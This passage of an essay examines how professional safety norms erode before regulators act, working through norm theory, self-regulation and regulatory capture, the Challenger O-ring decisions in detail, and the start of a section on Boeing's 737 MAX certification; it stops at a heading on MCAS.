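# How professional safety norms erode inside organisations before regulators or governments step in

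## What professional safety norms are and who upholds them

Outsiders often cannot judge the dangers of the work that doctors, engineers and scientists do, so most societies rely on these professionals to refuse unsafe work. A professional safety norm is their shared expectation about what they must do, or refuse to do, to protect others. Colleagues uphold it by approving of those who follow it and penalising those who break it. Norm erosion is a lasting fall in what a group requires of itself, without new evidence that the lower standard is safe. Historians, sociologists and official inquiries have looked for it at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, at Boeing, in German medicine, in American medical research and in an English children's heart unit. More recently, former employees and outside critics have accused AI companies of similar erosion. Each case raises the question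 of how people inside an institution stop refusing unsafe work before any regulator acts or any government takes control.

### The engineer who will not sign

Suppose an engineer has to approve the drawings for a footbridge. Her calculations show that one joint doesn't meet the strength standard. The client wants to start building next month and her manager tells her to sign, but she refuses.

The July 2019 version of the *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, published by the American National Society of Professional Engineers, requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If the client still insists on substandard plans, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.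 The code also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers and to keep confidences, so an engineer who refuses faces conflicting duties. It addresses this conflict by making public safety "paramount" and by letting engineers disclose facts where the law or the code authorises it.

An engineer may refuse to sign off on an unsafe design because of a law, a company rule, a private conviction, a safety norm, or several of these at once. A law binds her whether or not other engineers agree with it. A company rule comes from managers, who can withdraw it at short notice. A private conviction doesn't depend on anyone else, so she might refuse to design weapons and still respect the colleagues who do. A safety norm is shared. Her colleagues expect her to refuse, she knows they do, and they would think less of her, or report her, if she signed. Since any of the four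 can lead to the same refusal, the difference shows only when one of them is removed. The norm still exists if the company deletes its rule and the engineers go on refusing, but not if the rule stays in the manual and everybody signs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they both expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Behaviour often depends on these beliefs about other people's views rather than on what a person privately thinks is right. So an engineer who believes nobody should sign bad drawings may sign them anyway once she thinks everyone else does. People also misjudge each other's views quite often, so a group could in principle drop a norm that most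 of its members still privately hold.

According to the same encyclopedia entry, old patterns of behaviour often end abruptly, and there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, in the way that a legislature can change a law. A long record of good conduct is therefore weak protection against erosion, and a director who has let an expectation lapse probably cannot bring it back with a memo.

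### Self-regulation as a bargain

Self-regulation means that a profession or company sets and enforces its own standards. Adams, in *Professional Self-Regulation and the Public Interest in Canada*, describes what many sociologists call the "regulative bargain" behind it, in which the state lets a profession run its own affairs and the profession promises to use this power for the public's benefit. That promise includes disciplining its own members.

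The case for letting professions regulate themselves rests on the public's difficulty in judging their work. A legislator in British Columbia, defending a medical bill in 1886, said that the public could not always judge a physician's qualifications and usually discovered incompetence only after the harm was done. Economists use the term "experience goods" for things whose quality buyers learn only by using them, and *Human resources for health in Europe* gives this as the justification for self-regulation by health professionals. The book places countries on a continuum from complete professional autonomy to direct state control, and a country may be at different points for pay and for entry to the profession.

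Sceptics think the professions gained more from this deal than the public did. On the view that Adams traces to followers of Max Weber, professions seek licensing to keep out competitors and raise their incomes, and claiming to serve the public interest helps them get it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott wrote that professions' claims to fulfil social obligations were "merely paraded in the preambles to codes of professional ethics". Cohen (1973), in *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest*, found that state licensing, though meant to protect the public, had in many cases left professions "virtually autonomous". The early Canadian legislators whom Adams studied saw no conflict between protecting the public and benefiting a profession. The preamble to Ontario's 1868 dentistry act promised both protection to the public and privileges to dentists.

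The bargain is weak because it depends on members disciplining one another, and while the state trusts them to do so, nobody else does it. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited*, suggested that medicine's dominance might be threatened more by the profession's neglect of its promise to regulate itself than by outside forces. The later history that Adams summarises fits this fairly well, since the state stepped in in both Britain and Australia only after it had stopped trusting the professions to regulate themselves. After misconduct scandals, and with costs rising, British policymakers largely ended self-regulation in medicine and law and gave non-professionals the majority on the regulatory boards. Australia moved towards government-appointed regulators who take input from the professions.

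### Conscience, colleagues, employer, state

Four things can stop the footbridge engineer from signing off on something she shouldn't: her conscience, her colleagues, her employer and the state. If she ignores her conscience, she at least knows it. When the state fails, there are usually records, such as a licence or an inspection report, that a journalist or a legislature can ask to see. Colleagues and employers can fail without leaving a trace, because their failures are mostly omissions, as when a doctor does not report a colleague or a manager does not pass on a memo.

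Medicine has unusually good figures on whether professionals uphold their safety norms, because researchers asked doctors directly. The Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature* summarises a survey of 1,662 American physicians that Eric Campbell and colleagues conducted in 2003 and 2004. In the survey, 96% agreed that physicians should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who knew of such a colleague had failed to report at least once. Similarly, 93% said that doctors should report all medical errors, but 46% of those who knew of an error had failed to report one at least once.

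A second survey, *Physicians' perceptions, preparedness for reporting, and experiences* (2010), collected answers from 1,891 American physicians in 2009. Some 17% had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent colleague where they worked, and 67% of that group had reported the person. The most common reason for not reporting, which 58 physicians gave, was the belief that someone else was taking care of the problem. The next most common reasons were the belief that nothing would come of a report, which 46 gave, and fear of retribution, which 36 gave.

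In 2009, only 64% of the doctors surveyed agreed with the duty to report, compared with 96% about five years earlier. It probably isn't safe to treat this drop as evidence of erosion, because the later survey also covered psychiatry and the researchers may have worded or scored the question differently.

Official complaint records would miss most of this. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, a study of co-workers' reports on more than 35,000 physicians, warns that fear of retaliation may have kept co-workers from reporting some behaviour. A low number of reports can therefore reflect either good conduct or staff who are afraid to report.

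The employer's layer is even harder to observe. Doctors in hospitals and medical schools were the most likely to report in the 2009 survey, perhaps because a large institution gives them somewhere to take a complaint. But *A case for revisiting peer review*, which looks at how health organisations review their own doctors, notes that there is little research on the subject and that debates about self-regulation often overlook it. Employers are also the first to face production pressure, when schedules, budgets or competition reduce the time and money available for safety work. The NSPE code gives limited help here. It forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts, but it binds "real persons" rather than the corporation itself.

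A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No body licenses the people who do this work, and they share no settled professional code. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal article whose text seems several years older than its date, notes that software engineers lack a concrete ethical platform and treats their associations' principles as a form of self-regulation. The companies therefore write, apply and enforce most of the safety policies that bind them, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out. This leaves employers with much of the responsibility for upholding safety norms that a profession would otherwise share.

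### Capture, and the time before it

The state's layer can fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler, quotes a stricter definition from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School. Under their definition, regulation must turn consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so understaffing or error alone does not count as capture.

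Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often allege regulatory capture on the basis of a good story. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. Even so, Carpenter wrote in the online publication ProMarket that there are still no agreed warning signs for identifying capture.

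Political capture occurs when a government or party gains control of a profession's institutions and standards. It can do more damage than a state's failure to step in when norms erode, because the state is now giving the profession orders. A medical association or licensing board may still work efficiently while enforcing the opposite of what its members used to expect of each other.

The period before either kind of capture matters because an engineer whose code tells her to "notify the proper authorities" still has an authority worth notifying. If a standard had already fallen while the regulator was independent, capture cannot have caused this, and replacing the regulator will not by itself restore the standard. A government that takes over a profession also needs its members to comply, and how many refuse will depend partly on what they expected of one another before the takeover.

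### Telling erosion from revision

Standards also fall for good reasons. Some were too strict from the start, and others outlive the danger that they addressed. Calling every relaxation erosion would make the word useless, so a working test has to ask four things:

1. Did the standard fall, in practice as well as on paper?
2. Was there new evidence about safety, and did the change follow that evidence or follow a deadline, a budget or a competitor's move?
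3. Who carried the burden of proof: the people who said that the lower standard was safe, or the people who said that it was not?
4. Did the group acknowledge the change, in a form that others could read and contest?

The timing part of the second question comes from Barkett and colleagues, who propose that learning follows new safety information, while normalisation follows competitive events. The third question draws on their account of NASA, where engineers who wanted to stop a launch eventually had to prove it was unsafe.

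Suppose a firm that makes steel pressure vessels has a rule to hold each new vessel at one and a half times its working pressure for thirty minutes and reject any that leaks. Some engineers propose cutting the hold to ten minutes. They first test 400 vessels for the full thirty minutes and find that every leak appears within the first four. An outside inspector checks the records, and the firm issues a dated revision that gives the reasons. The new standard is lower, but this is revision rather than erosion because the change rests on new safety evidence, the people who wanted it had to make the case, and anyone can look it up.

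Now suppose the firm keeps its thirty-minute rule but its safety norm erodes on all four counts. One December, with a customer waiting, a supervisor passes a vessel that weeps (leaks slightly) at a weld. The vessel doesn't fail in service. He passes two more in the spring, and by the following year the inspectors call this "normal weeping" and have passed twenty such vessels. When a new inspector objects, her colleagues ask her to show that one of them will burst. Nobody has tested whether weeping welds are safe, and the manual still says to reject any leak.

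The inspectors would reply that twenty vessels had run without an accident, but this is weak evidence. If each weeping vessel had a chance *p* of failing in its first year, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in twenty would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 14%. So twenty vessels running for a year without failure cannot rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that one such vessel in eight will fail within a year. The 400 tests were better evidence mainly because they measured when leaks appear, which was the point in dispute, rather than the absence of a catastrophe.

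In real cases, the answers will often be mixed. A company that openly announces it is lowering a standard because its rivals have done so passes the fourth question but fails the second. Competition can also prompt people to reconsider a rule that was pointless, so suspicious timing does not prove the evidence is bad. Barkett and colleagues call their own criterion a partial discriminator and concede that staff departures and rewritten policies at AI companies are consistent with honest learning as well as drift.

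### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner called the years before a disaster the incubation period. He compared the public inquiries into three disasters in a 1976 article and extended the work in a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes his sequence as starting from a notionally normal state, in which people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes what has built up, and the disaster follows at once. After the rescue, people readjust their beliefs, and inquiries and their recommendations play a large part in this.

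Turner wanted to know why intelligent people miss signs of danger. He found that rigid beliefs lead them to dismiss complaints from outsiders, and that a "decoy" problem, real but smaller, can absorb their attention while a bigger one grows. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions fall out of date, or staff break regulations they have never heard of. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges. He also saw that powerful organisations get to specify which hazards count. He wrote that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

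Incubation and erosion overlap but are not the same. A danger can incubate while everyone follows a rule that no longer fits the technology. When the standard itself is lowered, the mechanism may be what the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal after it repeatedly causes no disaster. In the pressure-vessel firm, the weeping welds are a discrepant event in Turner's sense, and accepting them also lowers the requirement.

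His method has a weakness, which Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of accidents, pointed out. Investigations examine only systems that failed, not similar systems that didn't. Ignored complaints and outdated rules may be just as common in organisations where nothing went wrong. To find out how often such signs are not followed by a failure, someone would have to study those organisations too, and public inquiries have little reason to do so.

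## The Challenger launch decision, 1977 to 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance by studying this accident. It is unusually well documented because President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, that collected the memos and questioned the people who wrote them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* attributes the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. A NASA engineer had called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flew.

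### The joint and its O-rings

Each shuttle had two boosters, steel tubes packed with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made them in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each joint made there, called a "field joint", a lip on the upper segment slotted into a channel on the lower one. Two rubber loops called O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the booster inside the channel, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal surfaces and seal it, with the secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

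Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint. In 1977, engineers filled a test case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the gap opened instead, by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers didn't believe that this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests. A ring has to stay in contact with the metal as it moves apart, or gas gets past, and later tests showed that the secondary ring could lose contact altogether.

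Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, were more worried. One, Leon Ray, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one in January 1978 and the other in January 1979. In the second, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the branch chief, Thiokol apparently never received copies, and the basic design did not change.

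NASA's official view of the joint moved only slowly towards Ray's. In November 1980, it classed the joint as "1R", meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that a backup existed. In the same entry, NASA admitted that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum expected pressure. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that it might not, and they removed the "R" that December. Shuttle rules required a backup for such parts, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied any connection. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

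### How damage became acceptable

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. It was the worst damage to a primary ring ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Yet nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the next flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

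By 1984, NASA was handling such damage more formally. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps that repeated from flight to flight. The flight that NASA labelled 41-B set off one full turn of it:

1. A signal of danger appeared. In February 1984, 41-B came back with two eroded primary O-rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor.
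2. Officials acknowledged it. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a tracking record.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed.
4. Officials accepted the risk. On 30 March, headquarters approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
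5. NASA launched. Flight 41-C went up on 6 April and returned safely, with another eroded ring.

The worst erosion that Thiokol predicted was five thousandths of an inch, or about 5%, less than the worst it knew a ring could survive. More seriously, reviewers compared new damage with the last result they had accepted, rather than with the original standard, under which no gas should have reached the rings. Each concession was therefore small, and each safe return made the next concession easier to justify.

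The pattern repeated after flight 51-C in January 1985, which NASA launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet. Soot had blown past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat had affected a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", but warned in its 18-page analysis that low temperature had made the leakage more likely. By the headquarters review on 21 February, the analysis had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart listed redundancy as a reason to fly, although NASA had stopped classing the joint as redundant two years earlier, and cited the 41-C review as its authority.

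The prediction failed on flight 51-B, which flew in April 1985. When engineers took apart one of its nozzle joints, they found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum, and had never sealed. Only the secondary ring, which had also eroded, held back the gas. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that this cast doubt on the analysis for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that putty had hidden a faulty ring during a low-pressure leak check, and that a check at higher pressure would catch such a fault.

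The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas through to the rings. According to the Commission, raising the pressure on nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch increased the share of flights with damage there from 12% to 56%, and at 200 pounds it reached 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known of this effect and had accepted more frequent erosion in return for greater confidence that each ring could seal. The trade may have been defensible, but it made damage an expected result of a safety procedure.

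Mulloy also imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, which on paper barred further flights until someone fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it six times in a row. He explained to the Commission that a constraint obliged him to check, before each flight, whether the latest damage was still "within our experience base". But this base grew with every damaged ring, so the check became easier to pass as the joint's record got worse. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival persuades the player that the next shot is less risky. (Psychologists have since run experiments on how people read near misses.)

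Some of this was real learning. Thiokol later showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut away, and new safety evidence of this kind distinguishes revising a norm from eroding it. But most of the tests took place at room temperature, and after mission 51-B the engineers had seen a ring that never sealed.

### Temperature and the missing flights

Thiokol had good reason to suspect that cold impaired the O-rings' ability to seal. In early 1985, its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the rate at which the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a firing motor, the secondary O-ring had little chance of sealing after a third of a second.

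The engineers for *Challenger* faced a joint temperature of about 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. (The 36°F in some accounts, such as the Los Angeles Times (1986), is the air temperature.) On the evening before the launch, the participants discussed only the past flights with damage in the field joints, because they thought the others were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. These seven flights were at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest had the most damage and the warmest the second most, so the points made a rough U-shape, and people concluded that temperature had no visible effect. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the chart with and without the undamaged flights from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. With all the flights included, the link between cold and damage is hard to miss. The table sorts the 23 flights that Simonoff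 (1999) lists.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23. The chance that all of the four coldest would be among them is (7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20), or about 0.4%. That overstates the case somewhat, since the dividing line comes from looking at the data first. There is also a rival explanation, because all four cold flights came after Marshall raised the leak-check pressure on field joints to 200 pounds, which damaged rings by itself. But it doesn't account for the pattern. Among the fifteen flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warm ones did, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. (The Commission counted twenty warm flights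 rather than nineteen, apparently by including one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from all 23 flights to fit a logistic regression, a curve relating temperature to the probability of damage. They estimated that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure in a field joint. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced this minimum to 2%. The 13% figure deserves some caution because no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The comparison between the two figures is probably more reliable than either one alone. If the true risk was close to 13%, the launch would still have succeeded about seven times in eight, and 31°F would then have been added to the range of temperatures at which shuttles had flown safely.

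Nobody presented such an estimate that night. When NASA staff asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. His disadvantage went beyond one chart, since NASA had long resisted probabilistic risk analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

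### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol staff in Utah with NASA staff at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal, like trying to shove a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against that advice.

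At this point, the norm of refusal still held. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. So Thiokol had something close to a veto, and the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol withdrew its objection. Mulloy argued that the data hadn't changed the case for flying and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. By his own account, he may have added that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April.

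Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Then Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

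Lund later told the Rogers Commission that until then Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a motor was ready to fly. That evening, he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and it took him several days to realise that the roles had switched. Boisjoly also testified that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of a normal readiness review. Moving the burden of proof settled the argument, because the engineers had no such proof. Damaged seals had always held in the end, so they could offer only a physical reason to expect trouble and a lack of evidence that 31°F was safe. Under the usual rule, that lack of evidence would have been enough to stop the launch.

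Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew). Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the orbiter. Its managers told NASA they couldn't assure that it was safe to fly, and NASA went ahead. The Commission found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident. But it also thought NASA appeared to be asking Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. Two cases within half a day make it less likely that this reversal of the burden of proof was just the result of one heated phone call.

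### What headquarters knew

Rogers asked four officials at the top of the launch decision chain, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. All four said no, and the launch director added that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known.

Before the accident, Vaughan had agreed to give a paper on secrecy in organisations. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that it was to be about how an organisation's structure "keeps people from knowing and understanding", which she calls structural secrecy. Specialists divide up the work, each layer of management summarises for the next, and information fails to reach the people who need it even if nobody decides to hide it. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, describes knowledge scattered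 across silos.

Once people accept a defect as normal, a system for reporting anomalies will not pick it up. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, explained that every in-flight anomaly was supposed to reach his office for formal closure. Marshall's booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no such reports of it.

Structure is only part of the explanation, because people also made choices. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every case of erosion. They concluded that it was safe to keep flying, but the Commission judged that the history they presented was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. On the evening before the launch, a Marshall deputy suggested alerting Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Mulloy defended this decision, saying that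 the matter belonged at the project level and broke no launch rule. The Commission was troubled by what it saw as Marshall managers' habit of keeping serious problems to themselves.

### Culture, pressure and power

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, but she told Davies that what she had taken for violations were actions "completely consistent with NASA rules". In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the Commission misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. For example, waiving a launch constraint sounds like breaking a rule, but Mulloy described reviewing and waiving it as the procedure. In her view, engineers and managers followed the process and, through it, together built up a belief that the joint was an acceptable risk.

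She slightly overstates her case about the rules. NASA required launch constraints to be reported up to Aldrich's level, and Marshall didn't report this one. But her main point holds, because the dissenters had taken part in the process too. Boisjoly testified that the bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director, argued against the launch at Kennedy, but seven weeks earlier he had asked NASA in writing to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system. His colleague Brian Russell had drafted the reasons for closing it. When Rogers asked why anyone would close a problem that a task force was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

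The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. But in a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if the company didn't fix the joint soon, so people were already aware of that risk. Boisjoly also said he felt the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch.

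The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan substitutes culture for power. The caucus at Thiokol is evidence for his view. By that evening the engineers who spoke no longer believed that the joint was safe enough, at least in such cold, so a shared belief cannot explain why they lost. They lost because four managers had the authority to decide without them. McDonald kept arguing at Kennedy after the call, and told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that the decision was not his concern. Power may also explain the events of 1977 better than culture does, since Ray objected before acceptance had become routine and his superiors let the objection lapse.

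Vaughan's account best explains the years from 1981 to 1985, when capable engineers repeatedly signed off on damaged joints without anyone having to overrule them. Pressure from the customer best explains why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour, and the distribution of authority explains why the engineers could not stop the change. Vaughan's account is most useful for understanding how the norm had weakened beforehand. If Thiokol had refused to accept any erosion in 1984, Mulloy could not have answered its engineers in 1986 by citing two years of successful flights with eroded rings.

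All three explanations tend to miss how little the dissenters, by their own testimony, felt entitled to do once they had lost. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer, and that there was no point in his doing anything further. Today's NSPE code would have an overruled engineer notify others. That respect for rank helped make a divided company appear unanimous when the Marshall manager asked for objections.

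### Columbia

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint and changed how it ranked the shuttle's most dangerous parts. A National Academies committee that reviewed the new ranking method called it a significant step forward but raised some concerns. Boisjoly was more critical, writing in the article *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately re-examined its approach to risk.

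In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA had begun to treat the damage as routine repair work. According to Columbia Magazine, the investigation board's report echoed the findings on *Challenger*. Vaughan recalls that at a NASA lunch afterwards, a woman broke into tears and said she couldn't believe "we did this again".

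NASA went seventeen years without losing another shuttle, which suggests that the reforms after 1986 did some good, and the redesigned joint did not cause the second accident. But the redesign could only prevent joint failures. The habit of judging damage by whether the last flight had survived it carried over from the O-rings to the foam. To break it, reviewers would have had to compare each new piece of damage with the original requirement, however many flights had since returned safely. Writers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals and AI companies.

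## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Thiokol's engineers and the officials who approved the 1986 launch worked for separate organisations, but thirty years later many of the people who checked Boeing's new airliner, the 737 MAX, on the government's behalf were Boeing employees. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending it false readings.

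The fullest account of how Boeing came to build the aircraft this way is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Its dates and figures are better supported than its judgments about Boeing's culture because they come mostly from emails, internal documents and official audits.

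### The merger and the new engines

In 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, whose chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president. Four years later, Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago. Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the committee that schedules and costs had slowly displaced engineers' judgment in the years after the merger. They volunteered these accounts after two crashes, so hindsight may have coloured their memories. But Stonecipher had proudly described the same change before the MAX existed.

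Competition probably mattered at least as much as the merger. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the old 737, and that the company would probably design a new plane. That spring, American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, Boeing's European rival. By August, Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

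A manufacturer can update an old aircraft without lowering a safety standard, but Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per MAX if the regulator required such training. Southwest had 200 on firm order by 2017, so a requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

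The objective gave managers a reason to turn down engineers' proposals. In 2013, an engineer asked for a computed airspeed reading to check the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training. A year earlier, the programme had cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

### Delegated oversight

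The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new American airliner. For more than fifty years, it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checks on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated oversight. It delegates because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and because it has never had enough staff to check everything itself. Regulators in other countries also delegate checks to manufacturers.

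In 2005, the FAA set up a new version of the arrangement, in which it authorises a unit inside the company. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that this had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who did the work. During the MAX's development, Boeing paid these people, called authorised representatives, to judge whether its designs met the FAA's rules.

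The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work to Boeing and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. An international review in 2019 counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior, and about 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work, more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

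The FAA already had reason to doubt this arrangement. In a 2015 settlement with Boeing, it required the two most senior people in the company's delegated unit to stop advocating for Boeing. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that trusting a profit-making company to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature".

The committee calls the result regulatory capture, though understaffing alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition. The better evidence is that FAA managers twice overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft staff survey in 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. Two decisions and a survey of perceptions may not be enough to meet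 the stricter definition, but they suggest that FAA engineers who refused to approve something couldn't count on their managers' support.

### How MCAS grew

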